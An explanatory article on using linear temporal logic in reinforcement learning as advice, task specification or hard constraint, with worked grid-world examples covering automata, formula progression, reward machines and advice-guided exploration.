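# Temporal-logic advice and task specifications for deep reinforcement learning

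## What does it mean to advise or instruct a learning agent in temporal logic?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing events over time, such as "get the key, then reach the door, and never step on a nail". Researchers have used LTL formulas to suggest how an agent might go about a task, to define the task itself, or to rule out certain moves. The same formula can produce agents that behave differently depending on which of these ways it is used.

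### The learning problem

The standard model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). In the definition that *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow temporal-logic tasks, uses, an MDP has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a discount factor γ, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The agent's policy gives a probability to each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

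$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. If every episode is sure to end, γ can be 1, and then the return is just the sum of the rewards.

The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities or where the rewards are, so it has to explore. *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the drawbacks of exploring with a grid world in which the agent moves one square at a time in four directions. The grid contains a locked red door, a key that the agent picks up automatically on arrival, and some squares with nails. Each action earns −1, except that entering a nail square earns −10, and reaching the red door with the key earns +1000 and ends the episode.

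That +1000 is a sparse reward. Until the agent happens to reach the key and then the door, the rewards it has seen don't help it find either. Toro Icarte and colleagues also generated ten harder maps, each with four rooms of 25 by 25 squares in a row, a key in every room, and holes that ended the episode with a penalty of 1000. Their baseline, R-MAX, explores systematically by assuming that every untried move gives the maximum reward. It never reached the last door in 50,000 training steps, although a person looking at the map could have told it in one line what to try.

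### From states to traces

To pass on that line, the person and the agent need a shared vocabulary of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state. Three are enough here: *key* (the agent is at the key), *door* (the agent is at the door) and *nail* (the agent is on a nail). A labelling function takes a state and returns the set of propositions true in it. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021), a paper on training one network to follow many LTL instructions, describes this function as a collection of event detectors. In a grid world, the detectors only compare coordinates. On a robot, they might be classifiers running on camera images, and if one wrongly detects an event, the formula is evaluated as if that event had happened.

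Over an episode the labelling function turns the sequence of states into a trace, a sequence of sets of true propositions. Take five squares in a row: start, nail, key, an empty square, door. An agent that walks straight along the row produces the trace

∅, {nail}, {key}, ∅, {door}.

A formula can constrain only what the trace records. An instruction to avoid nails does not protect the agent from holes, and the designer cannot write an instruction to avoid holes without a proposition for them.

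### What the operators mean

LTL adds two temporal operators, X and U, to ordinary propositional logic. The simplest formulas are single atomic propositions, such as *key*, and longer ones combine shorter ones using ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), X and U. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas, short or long. A formula is true or false at a position in a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position, position 0. Two more operators, F and G, are abbreviations.

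- **X φ** ("next"): φ is true at the next position. *X key*: one step from now the agent is at the key.
- **φ U ψ** ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that one. *¬door U key*: the agent keeps away from the door until it reaches the key. The key has to come at some point, so an agent that avoids both forever fails.
- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later position. *F door*: the agent gets to the door sooner or later. As Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, point out, this is the same as *true U φ*.
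- **G φ** ("always"): φ is true now and at every later position. *G ¬nail*: the agent never stands on a nail. This is the same as *¬F ¬φ*.

(Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.)

The operators nest, and each one shifts the point of evaluation along the trace. The instruction about the key, the door and the nails becomes

F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail.

F includes the present, so without the X, a single state in which *key* and *door* were both true would satisfy the first half. The first half allows the agent to visit the door before the key, as long as it later visits the key and then the door. Forbidding the early visit requires the U formula above.

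The straight walk does not satisfy the formula, because only the first half is true. The agent is at the key at position 2 and at the door at position 4. F door is therefore true at position 3, so X F door is true at position 2. This makes key ∧ X F door true at position 2, and the first half of the formula true at position 0. The second half requires every position to be free of nails, but there are nails at position 1.

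Suppose the agent steps around the nail instead: down one square, across two, up one, then on to the door. The trace is

∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {key}, ∅, {door}.

The key comes at position 4, the door comes at position 6, and *nail* never appears. Both halves of the formula are true, so the trace satisfies it.

### Finite and infinite traces

Both of those traces end, but LTL in its original form applies to infinite traces. The difference is a technicality for some formulas but completely changes the meaning of others.

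With infinite traces, formulas differ in how much of a trace an observer has to see to know whether it satisfies them. *F goal* can be confirmed in finite time, because it is satisfied once the agent has been at the goal, whatever happens later. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) uses the term "good prefix" for a beginning that guarantees satisfaction however the trace continues. No finite observation can refute *F goal*, since the agent might still get there. *G ¬nail* can be refuted in finite time but not confirmed. Any beginning that includes a nail is a "bad prefix", which guarantees violation, but even after a million steps without a nail, the agent might still encounter one. *G F goal*, which requires the agent to return to the goal infinitely often, has neither kind of prefix, because after any finite beginning the trace could still satisfy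 or violate the formula.

Familiar control problems differ in whether a finite trace can confirm or refute them. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses Mountain-Car, where a car has to reach a goal, as *F goal*; Cart-Pole, where a pole has to stay balanced, as *G up*; and Pendulum-Swing-Up, where a pendulum has to swing up and then stay up, as *F G up*. No finite trace can confirm or refute *F G up*, and the same is true of *G F goal*. Touching one nail refutes the key-door-nails formula, but no finite trace can confirm it, because the agent might touch a nail next. An agent can also violate the formula by wandering forever without touching a nail or finding the key, in which case no single step reveals the violation.

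Reinforcement learning mostly happens in finite episodes, though. LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied as a logic in its own right in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, keeps the grammar of LTL but interprets it over finite traces. As *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) explains, F, G and U range only over positions up to the end of the trace, and X φ requires that a next position exist. X φ is therefore false at the last position, whatever φ is. Every formula is true or false by the end of the episode, and the key-door-nails formula is decided when the agent opens the door.

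Some formulas say less over a finite trace than over an infinite one. Consider *G F goal* over a finite trace. At the last position, *F goal* is true only if the agent is at the goal, and in that case it is also true at every earlier position. The whole formula therefore means only that the episode ends at the goal. Similarly, a pendulum that happens to be passing through the top when the episode ends satisfies *G F up*. De Giacomo and Vardi had warned of this problem, and *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats the warning that directly nested temporal operators make for uninteresting formulas in LTLf. Many formulas that people actually write mean the same thing on finite and infinite traces. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali suggest in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014) that this may be why the literature had wrongly blurred the two readings. Toro Icarte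 and colleagues use the finite reading and evaluate their formulas on the states of one episode.

### Advice, specification, constraint

In the earlier example of five squares in a row, walking straight over the nail takes four actions and earns −10 − 1 − 1 + 1000 = 988. Going around takes six actions and earns 995, so the route with the higher reward also satisfies the formula F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail. But the reward for stepping on a nail is only nine points lower than for an ordinary step. If a wall made the detour 20 steps longer than the straight walk, the detour would earn 23 × (−1) + 1000 = 977. The policy with the highest reward would then cross the nail, which violates the formula. What the agent does in that case depends on the role of the formula.

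As **advice**, the formula affects only the order in which the agent tries things, and the reward still defines success. Toro Icarte and colleagues use "advice" to mean a recommendation that may be suboptimal, incomplete or wrong. An advised agent leaves the nail square for later, so it will probably find the detour first and collect 977. With enough further exploration, it also tries the nail square, discovers the route worth 988, and switches to it.

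As a **specification**, the formula itself defines success. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the agent a reward of +1 when the formula becomes certainly true, −1 when it becomes certainly false, and 0 otherwise. The −1 per step, the −10 and the +1000 no longer apply. Crossing the nail now counts the same as any other failure, so the trained agent takes the detour, though not necessarily quickly. Yang and colleagues define the value of a policy under an LTL objective as its satisfaction probability, the chance that the trace it produces satisfies the formula, so a 24-step detour and 500 steps of wandering that avoid the nail are equally good. Applying a discount factor below 1 to the +1 restores a preference for the shorter route.

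As a **hard constraint**, the formula removes actions, and the agent maximises the original reward with whatever is left. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this with a "shield", a component that either gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. These shields enforce safety properties, whose violations always show up within a finite number of steps, so they can enforce the second half of the example formula, G ¬nail, but not the first, F(key ∧ X F door). In the grid, the shield for G ¬nail only has to delete moves onto nail squares. In general, a shield has to look further ahead, which requires at least a coarse model of the environment. In the paper's example of a car heading for a cliff, the shield must slow the car long before the edge. The shielded agent takes the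 detour, as the agent with the specification does, and earns 977. During training, an agent with only the specification will probably step on some nails while it learns that doing so earns −1, whereas the shielded agent never touches one and so can never find out that the nail route was worth more.

The three approaches differ more if the wall extends so far that the only route to the door crosses the nail. The advised agent crosses the nail and opens the door. Every policy satisfies the specification with probability zero, so the formula gives the agent no reason to prefer reaching the door to standing still. The shielded agent can never reach the door and keeps walking about, losing a point per step.

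Toro Icarte and colleagues object to constraints because they can eliminate the optimal policy. In one of their own experiments, the formula was too permissive instead. On a 25 by 50 grid, they advised the agent only to get the key and then go to the door. The first policy it found did so in the fewest possible steps, but it went straight over nails and earned less than it could have. Because the formula was advice, the agent went on to improve; if it had been a specification, the agent would have had no reason to. This is a fair argument for advice as long as the reward is right. If the nails stand for scratches on a wheel, −10 may well be the correct penalty and G ¬nail too strict. If they stand for people in a robot's path, the −10 is wrong, and an agent that treats G ¬nail as mere advice will learn to run people over whenever the detour is long enough.

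### Where the idea came from

The three roles have separate origins. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, introduced F and G for proving programs correct, especially programs that are not supposed to halt, such as operating systems. A typical requirement was that the system eventually grant every request: G(request → F granted). In planning, Bacchus and Kabanza wrote domain knowledge as temporal formulas and had their planner, TLPlan, abandon any partial plan that violated them, which is the constraint role applied to search. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, had already attached rewards in MDPs to temporal formulas, an early form of specification. Advice to learners began without temporal logic. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let a human observer write short programs, which they inserted into the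 neural network that estimated the value of the agent's actions and then refined through further training. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) reproduce a sample: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle near to the north, move east, then north. Rules like this name the actions to take. In a first version of the grid-world work from 2017, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues switched to LTL so that the adviser could name conditions to reach or avoid and leave the moves to the agent. "Eventually get the key" is a short formula, but it is not clear how to write it as if-then rules about single moves.

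## How is a formula turned into something the agent can track step by step?

An agent starts in the middle of a three-square corridor, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The task F(key ∧ X F door) requires it to reach the key and later the door. From the middle, the agent should go left if it has not yet reached the key and right if it has. At the door, it should turn back if it has not yet reached the key; otherwise it has finished. If the state contains only the agent's position, a policy that depends only on the current state can't distinguish these cases. A policy that always makes the same move from the middle will miss either the key or the door. Choosing a direction at random there eventually completes the task but wastes steps.

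Reward has the same problem, because a reward for "door after key" is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the past as well as on the current state and action. Some environments store the missing fact in the state, for instance by deleting a collected key from the map, but a designer can't count on that for every formula. Giving the policy its whole history would also work, but the history grows with every step and most of it is irrelevant. Two standard methods keep only what the formula needs. One uses an automaton that changes state as the episode unfolds, and the other, called progression, rewrites the formula itself.

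### A finite automaton for the key, the door and the nails

*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) defines a deterministic finite automaton as an alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and letter, and a set of accepting states. Here a letter is the set of propositions that are true at one step, so the three propositions *key*, *door* and *nail* give eight possible letters. A trace is a word, meaning a sequence of letters, and the automaton accepts a finite trace if the last letter leaves it in an accepting state.

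For F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail, read over finite traces, four states are enough:

| State | Situation | Next state if *nail* is true | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial) | no nail yet, key not reached | dead | q1 if *key*, else q0 |
| q1 | no nail yet, key reached, door still to come | dead | q2 if *door*, else q1 |
| q2 (accepting) | no nail yet, key and then door reached | dead | q2 |
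| dead | nail touched | dead | dead |

The letter {key, door} moves the automaton from q0 only to q1, because the X operator in the formula requires a door at a later step.

The detour around the nail produced the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {key}, ∅, {door}. The automaton stays in q0 for four letters, moves to q1 at the key, stays there for one letter and moves to q2 at the door, so it accepts. The straight walk produced ∅, {nail}, {key}, ∅, {door}. The nail sends the automaton to the dead state, from which it cannot reach an accepting state, so the later key and door have no effect. Reaching q2 is not final until the episode ends, because a nail after the door would still lead to the dead state.

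### Tasks without a last step

An infinite trace has no final state, so a Büchi automaton accepts a trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For *G F goal*, the automaton needs only two states. It enters the accepting state whenever the agent is at the goal and the other state whenever it is not.

*F G a* requires *a* to become true and then stay true forever, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it. If one could, it would have to visit an accepting state after enough consecutive steps with *a*, because *a* might continue forever. We could then build a trace that repeatedly has one step without *a*, followed by steps with *a* until the next accepting visit. The automaton would accept this trace because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but the trace violates *F G a* because *a* also fails infinitely often.

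A nondeterministic automaton avoids this problem because it can have several possible next states and accepts if at least one run succeeds, such as the run that switches to checking *a* at the right moment. But in a random environment, the right moment may depend on events that have not happened yet. Lidell and Piterman (2026) explain in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* that probabilistic systems call for more determinism, and that limit-deterministic automata help because they make only finitely many choices.

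The states of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) fall into two parts. The second part contains all the accepting states, has exactly one next state for each letter, and has no way out. The only choices are jump transitions, written ε, which lead from the first part to the second without reading a letter. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, illustrate this with (F G a) ∨ F b:

- From the initial state q0, a letter containing *b* leads to the accepting state q1, where the automaton stays forever.
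- A jump leads from q0 to another accepting state, q2. The automaton stays in q2 as long as *a* is true at every step, and the first step without *a* ends its chances.

In the trace {a}, ∅, {a}, {a}, …, *a* stays true from the third step on and *b* never occurs. A run that jumps at the start fails at the second letter. A run that jumps just before the third letter succeeds, so the automaton accepts the trace. A run that never jumps stays in q0, which is not accepting.

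In reinforcement learning, the policy decides when to jump. Jackermeier and Abate add the jumps to the agent's actions, and taking one changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. If the agent jumps too early and *a* then fails, the run fails too, even if the agent later reaches *b*. Jumping late doesn't lower the satisfaction probability, because *F G a* sets no deadline, so the agent can wait until it is somewhere it can stay. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives a construction for arbitrary LTL formulas in which every accepting run makes exactly one choice, so one jump is always enough.

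### Running the automaton alongside the environment

The product MDP joins the two systems. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, and its actions are the environment's actions A plus the automaton's jumps. In Jackermeier and Abate's definition, the transition probabilities are

$$P^{\varphi}\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } a\in A \text{ and } q'=\delta(q,L(s)),\\ 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is a jump from } q \text{ to } q' \text{ and } s'=s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

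where L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition function. (Some papers use the label of the new state s′ instead.) The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the agent can again choose from the current state alone. In the corridor, the policy goes left at (middle, q0) and right at (middle, q1). The satisfaction probability is now the probability of visiting accepting automaton states infinitely often.

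A 25 by 50 grid has 1,250 squares, so its product with the four-state automaton has 5,000 states, which a program could list. If the agent sees camera images instead, there are too many pairs of image and automaton state to list, and the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities anyway. Jackermeier and Abate therefore never build the product. They store the current automaton state q, look up its successor after each step from the propositions observed, and give the policy both s and q.

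The same shortcut works for agents that plan ahead. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) trains an agent that learns a model of its environment and searches through possible futures in it. The program computes product states only when the search reaches them. It also abandons a branch and assigns it a value of 0 as soon as the automaton enters a group of states that it can't leave and that rules out acceptance. Such a group serves the same purpose as the dead state in the nail example.

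### Rewriting the formula instead

Progression needs no separate automaton. After each step, it replaces the formula with what remains to be done. If σ is the set of propositions true at the current step, the rules that Vaezipoor and colleagues use, taken from Bacchus and Kabanza's work on planning, are:

- prog(σ, p) = true if p is in σ, and false otherwise
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ)
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ)
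- prog(σ, X φ) = φ
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ)

The last rule means that either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole formula carries over to the next step. It implies that prog(σ, F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ and prog(σ, G φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ G φ. Under these rules, a trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the rewritten one.

Now apply them to F(key ∧ X F door). On an empty square, *key* becomes false, so the bracket becomes false and the original formula is left. At the key, the bracket becomes true ∧ F door, and the result is

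F door ∨ F(key ∧ X F door).

Any trace that satisfies the second half also reaches the door, so the formula simplifies to F door. When the agent reaches the door, this becomes true ∨ F door, which simplifies to true.

If G ¬nail is added to the formula, it is still left after the key and the door, provided the agent has avoided nails. Each step without a nail turns G ¬nail into true ∧ G ¬nail, which simplifies to G ¬nail, while a step onto a nail turns it into false. On the infinite reading, G ¬nail never becomes true, so an agent that earns its +1 only when the formula becomes true never earns it, however well it performs.

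One repair is to stop forbidding nails once the task is complete:

¬nail U (key ∧ X(¬nail U door)).

If no square holds both a key and a nail, this formula progresses to ¬nail U door when the agent reaches the key, and then to true when it reaches the door. Hitting a nail before the door makes the formula false. It permits nails after the door, which is harmless if the episode stops there. Jackermeier and Abate include similar nested until formulas among their test tasks.

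The other fix is to use LTLf, which assigns a truth value to whatever remains of the formula when the episode ends. For this formula, a remaining G counts as true and a remaining F as false, so the episode succeeds if only G ¬nail remains and fails if F door ∧ G ¬nail remains. Formulas with X need more care because X is false at the last position. De Giacomo and colleagues also use a weak next, which is true there.

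Neither repair works for *G F goal*. At the goal, the formula progresses to itself, and elsewhere it progresses to *F goal ∧ G F goal*, which is equivalent to *G F goal*. Jackermeier and Abate say that Vaezipoor and colleagues' method handles only finite-horizon tasks because it relies on progression. Progression is still useful for infinite tasks, though. Esparza and colleagues progress *F goal* until it becomes true, count that as one accepting visit, and start again from *F goal*. This produces a Büchi automaton for *G F goal*.

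### How large the automaton can get

The four states of the key-door-nails automaton correspond to four progressed formulas: the original; F door ∧ G ¬nail; G ¬nail; and false. Progression therefore also builds the automaton one state at a time, with formulas as the states. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes this technique as standard. It lets a program construct only the states it needs.

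Esparza and colleagues use the same idea to bound the number of states. Here, a formula's pieces are its propositions, negated propositions and subformulas that begin with a temporal operator. On any trace, the rewritten formula is a combination of these pieces with "and" and "or". A formula with *n* pieces has at most $2^{2^n}$ such combinations that are distinct in propositional logic. F(key ∧ X F door) has five pieces, so the bound is $2^{32}$, more than four billion, although the actual number of states is three.

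De Giacomo and colleagues report that the doubly exponential worst case is rare in practice for LTLf. For infinite traces, Esparza and colleagues obtain nondeterministic Büchi automata of singly exponential size, but their LDBAs can be doubly exponential, and for some formulas this is unavoidable. Hau and Abate prefer LDBAs to Rabin automata, which are deterministic but have a more complicated acceptance condition. One of their reasons is that Rabin automata can grow doubly exponentially, but LDBAs have the same worst case. Their stronger reason is that Büchi acceptance makes it easier to construct a reward. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) tries to limit automaton size by splitting an LTL formula into finite-trace components. The automaton for each component can be reduced to its smallest equivalent before they are combined.

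De Giacomo and colleagues show that a progressed LTLf formula can also be exponentially longer than the original, although its smallest automaton is never larger than the original's. The added length matters when a network takes the progressed formula as its instruction.

Conjunctions are a common cause of large automata. For example, the formula F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₁₀ requires the agent to visit ten places in any order. A single deterministic automaton for it needs 1,024 states, one for each subset of places already visited. Ten two-state automata, one per place, record the same information with 20 states in total. In their work on advice, Toro Icarte and colleagues save states this way by using a translator that produces a set of small nondeterministic automata, all of which must accept. The key-door-nails formula gives one automaton for the key and the door and one for the nails. Because the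 automata are nondeterministic, the program tracks every state that each one could be in. For the key-and-door automaton, this set is {u0} at the start, {u0, u1} after the key, and {u0, u1, u2} after the door, where u2 is accepting.

Keeping the automata separate also preserves the advice after the agent violates part of it. In the single automaton, stepping on a nail erases the record of whether the agent has the key. With two automata, it empties only the nail automaton's set of states. Toro Icarte and colleagues then restore the previous set, so the advice continues to discourage stepping on nails and still directs the agent to the door.

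*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses conjunctions in the related problem of computing a strategy that succeeds whatever the environment does. Its program solves each conjunct first and can stop as soon as one proves impossible. It solved a notable number of problems that other programs could not. Splitting the automaton helps a learning agent less. It reduces storage and translation time, but the ten-place task still has 1,024 situations, and the agent may have to act differently in each.

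### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches rewards to an automaton, whereas an automaton built from a formula only separates success from failure. A reward machine has a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states F, a reward function, and a transition function that maps the current machine state and the set of true propositions to the next machine state. In the simple version, each transition has a numerical reward. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function over the environment's states and actions.

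In the running example, an agent in an office must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The machine stays in u₀ until the agent gets the coffee, then moves to u₁. Delivering the coffee from u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while breaking a decoration in either state ends it with no reward. The reward is non-Markovian in the agent's position alone but Markovian in position and machine state together, as in the product MDP.

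A designer can turn a formula's finite automaton into a reward machine by assigning a reward to each transition, for instance 1 on entering an accepting state and 0 elsewhere, though choosing good values is a separate problem. The designer can also write a reward machine directly and reward partial progress. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026), a robot receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching three places in order. Krug and Neider's main criticism of reward machines is that someone has to write a labelling function for each environment. Their version instead defines transitions directly by conditions on the raw state, such as bounds on a coordinate.

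Reward machines can also describe patterns that LTL can't. Two states are enough to check whether the agent has visited the key an even number of times, but no LTL formula expresses this. Automata that have LTL equivalents are called counter-free. In *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022) translate these automata into LTL formulas, which can have triply exponential length.

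### What finite memory cannot hold

A finite machine needs only two states to track whether a count is odd or even, but it can't track a count that has no limit. Suppose the agent must deliver exactly as many parcels as it has collected. With 100 machine states, at least two of the counts from 0 to 100 lead to the same state, so the machine can't distinguish them even though they require different numbers of deliveries. If episodes have a maximum length, the count is limited and a large enough machine can track it. Retracing a route is harder because there can be as many as 4¹⁰, or about a million, different routes of ten moves in a grid, and the machine needs a separate state for each. Nested procedure calls, where each call must finish before the one that started it, can go to any depth, so no fixed number of states is enough to track them.

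Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to reward machines. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent item. In their maze task, the agent must find a treasure and return by the same route. The machine pushes each move onto the stack on the way in, then removes one item per step on the way out and checks that the agent makes the opposite move. Because an unlimited stack allows unlimited product states, they also train policies whose input includes only the top *k* stack items. In the maze, one item is enough because it determines the next move.

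An agent that saw only the top item of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. An agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze. Varricchione and colleagues also tested an earlier extension from *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), which adds counters instead of a stack. Two counters are in principle more powerful than one stack, but they have to store the route as a single large number. One counter-based agent learned the task in the smallest maze, and another didn't learn it in any. This was partly because updating the number took so many operations that episodes probably hit a limit on computing time. In a task that only required matching two counts, one counter-based agent did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

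Varricchione and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn to remember earlier events using a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, instead of a stack machine. In a continuous environment, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then touch others in an order that depended on the first eight. On the larger map, the agent with the stack machine completed the task consistently from the 20th training episode, while the agent with the recurrent network did not learn it.

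## How can advice steer exploration without excluding the best policy?

Tracking a formula shows which part of the advice the agent has yet to follow, but not which move to try next. If the advice is to get the key, an agent that has never moved right doesn't know whether moving right would help. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore rank untried moves by a rough estimate of distance. The agent still tries all of them eventually, so advice can delay the discovery of the best policy but not prevent it. Later methods change the probability of each action instead. Whether the agent can still find the best policy then depends on how long the bias lasts and how the agent learns.

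### From a formula to a ranking of moves

The background estimate h_B(s, a, ℓ) is the number of steps the agent will probably need to make ℓ true if it starts by taking action a in state s. Here ℓ is a proposition or its negation. In the grid world, the estimate for reaching an object is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, minus 1 if the action points towards the object and plus 1 if it does not. For an agent three squares to the left of the key, the estimates are:

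- moving right: 3 − 1 = 2
- moving left, up or down: 3 + 1 = 4

Walls don't affect these estimates, so moving right scores 2 even if a wall blocks the way. For a negation such as ¬nail, the estimate is 1 if the action would put the agent on the nail and 0 otherwise.

Since the edges of an automaton can have compound conditions, Toro Icarte and colleagues extend the estimate with two rules:

$$h(s,a,\psi\wedge\chi)=\max\{h(s,a,\psi),\,h(s,a,\chi)\},\qquad h(s,a,\psi\vee\chi)=\min\{h(s,a,\psi),\,h(s,a,\chi)\}.$$

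If the estimate is 2 for the key and 5 for a cookie, "key or cookie" gets the minimum, 2, and "key and cookie" gets the maximum, 5. The maximum can be far too optimistic. If the key and the cookie are on different squares, the agent can never be at both at once, but the estimate is still 5.

The program then looks for edges that bring an automaton closer to acceptance. An edge from q to q′ is "useful" if q is not accepting and some path leads from q′ to an accepting state without going through q. The automaton for F(key ∧ X F door) has two useful edges: one from u0 to u1 with the condition *key*, and one from u1 to u2 with the condition *door*. Each state also has a loop back to itself with the condition *true*. These loops are not useful under the definition; if they were, every move would count as progress, because every move satisfies *true*.

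The guidance formula uses "or" to join the conditions on all useful edges from the current automaton states. At the start it is *key*. After the agent reaches the key, the automaton could be in u0 or u1, so the guidance formula becomes *key ∨ door*. The score of a move is its estimate for the guidance formula, and lower scores are better.

A second formula, the warning formula, requires every automaton to have at least one edge it can follow, including loops. The key-and-door automaton can always follow a loop, but the automaton for G ¬nail can continue only if the agent is not on a nail. The warning formula therefore reduces to ¬nail, and a move gets a warning if its estimate for this formula is not 0. Warnings continue even after the agent steps on a nail.

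### Choosing which move to try

Plain R-MAX heads for the nearest untried move. The advised version chooses among all the untried moves it can reach through known moves. It picks the one with the lowest score that has no warning, using distance only to break ties. If every reachable untried move has a warning, it picks the one with the lowest score.

Suppose the agent is three squares to the left of the key and the square to its right has a nail. Moving right has the best score, 2, but it has a warning. The other three moves score 4. If the agent goes up, moving right and moving down from the new square both score 3. Moving down returns it to its starting square, but it wastes at most one attempt on this, because in a deterministic grid one attempt reveals what a move does. The agent then passes above the nail, with scores that fall from 3 to 0, and reaches the key.

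On a map where the only route to the door crosses a nail, the agent explores everything on its own side before it tries the nail square.

### Why bad advice cannot hide the best policy

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, for any MDP with deterministic transitions, their algorithm returns an optimal policy after finitely many training steps. Whatever the advice, the agent plans a route to an untried move whenever it can reach one. Each episode ends after finitely many steps and the number of moves is finite, so the agent eventually tries every move it can reach. It then has an exact model of the reachable part of the environment and computes the best policy from the rewards, without using the advice.

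The theorem gives no guarantee about how good the policy is before step N₀, which on a large map may be far beyond any realistic training run. It also doesn't cover random environments, where the agent would need to repeat each move and could still only estimate the probabilities. Toro Icarte and colleagues expect their method to get close to the optimum there, as R-MAX does, but leave this for further work.

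### What the advice gained and what it cost

On the 25 by 50 map, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 20 trials and evaluated the agent's best current policy after every 100 training steps. The advised agents slowly improved on their first policies until they reached the optimum, even when given deliberately misleading advice to visit every nail. Worse advice led to worse policies early on.

Plain R-MAX performed badly at first, but it reached the optimum sooner than agents advised to get the key, or to get the key and then go to the door. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between learning the model quickly and heading for promising states. R-MAX tries nearby untried moves, so it spends few steps walking between them. An advised agent walks past some untried moves to reach ones with better scores, and must return for the others later. This extra walking is wasted if training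 is long enough to explore the whole map.

The ten random four-room maps were too big to explore fully in the 50,000 steps allowed. Every square had a one-in-nine chance of being a hole, which makes about 280 holes per map. Plain R-MAX learns about a hole only by falling in, and it has to learn this separately for each direction of approach. Each room also contained three cookies worth 10 points each. With five trials per map for each piece of advice, the median results were:

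| Advice | Result within 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | Never reached the last door |
| For every key, get it and then go to a door | Always fell into a hole before reaching its target |
| Avoid nails and holes | Better |
| Both of the above, with or without "get all the cookies" | Best |

The advice about keys and doors probably failed when used alone because the distance estimate ignores holes, so it led the agent straight towards them.

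The comparison with plain R-MAX isn't entirely fair, though, because the advised agent started with information that R-MAX had to discover by exploring. The distance estimate uses the coordinates of every key and door, and the warnings use those of every nail and hole. Some of the improvement comes from this extra information rather than from the formula.

### Making progress more likely

R-MAX plans its exploration, but many reinforcement learners explore by occasionally choosing an action at random. Q-learning, for instance, estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Under the usual "ε-greedy" rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε.

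Kantaros (2022), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, splits ε into two parts. With probability δₑ the agent acts at random, and with probability δ_b it takes the action that seems most likely to advance the automaton. The formula in this case is the task itself, and the reward comes from the automaton's acceptance condition. The bias does not alter that reward. The program chooses the biased action as follows:

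1. Before training, it counts the fewest transitions from each automaton state to an accepting state. It ignores transitions that would require the robot to be in two places at once.
2. During training, it finds the environment states that would bring the automaton one transition closer to acceptance.
3. It finds the shortest path to one of these states in the model learned so far, avoiding states that would trigger some other transition.
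4. It picks the action with the highest estimated probability of reaching the next state on that path.

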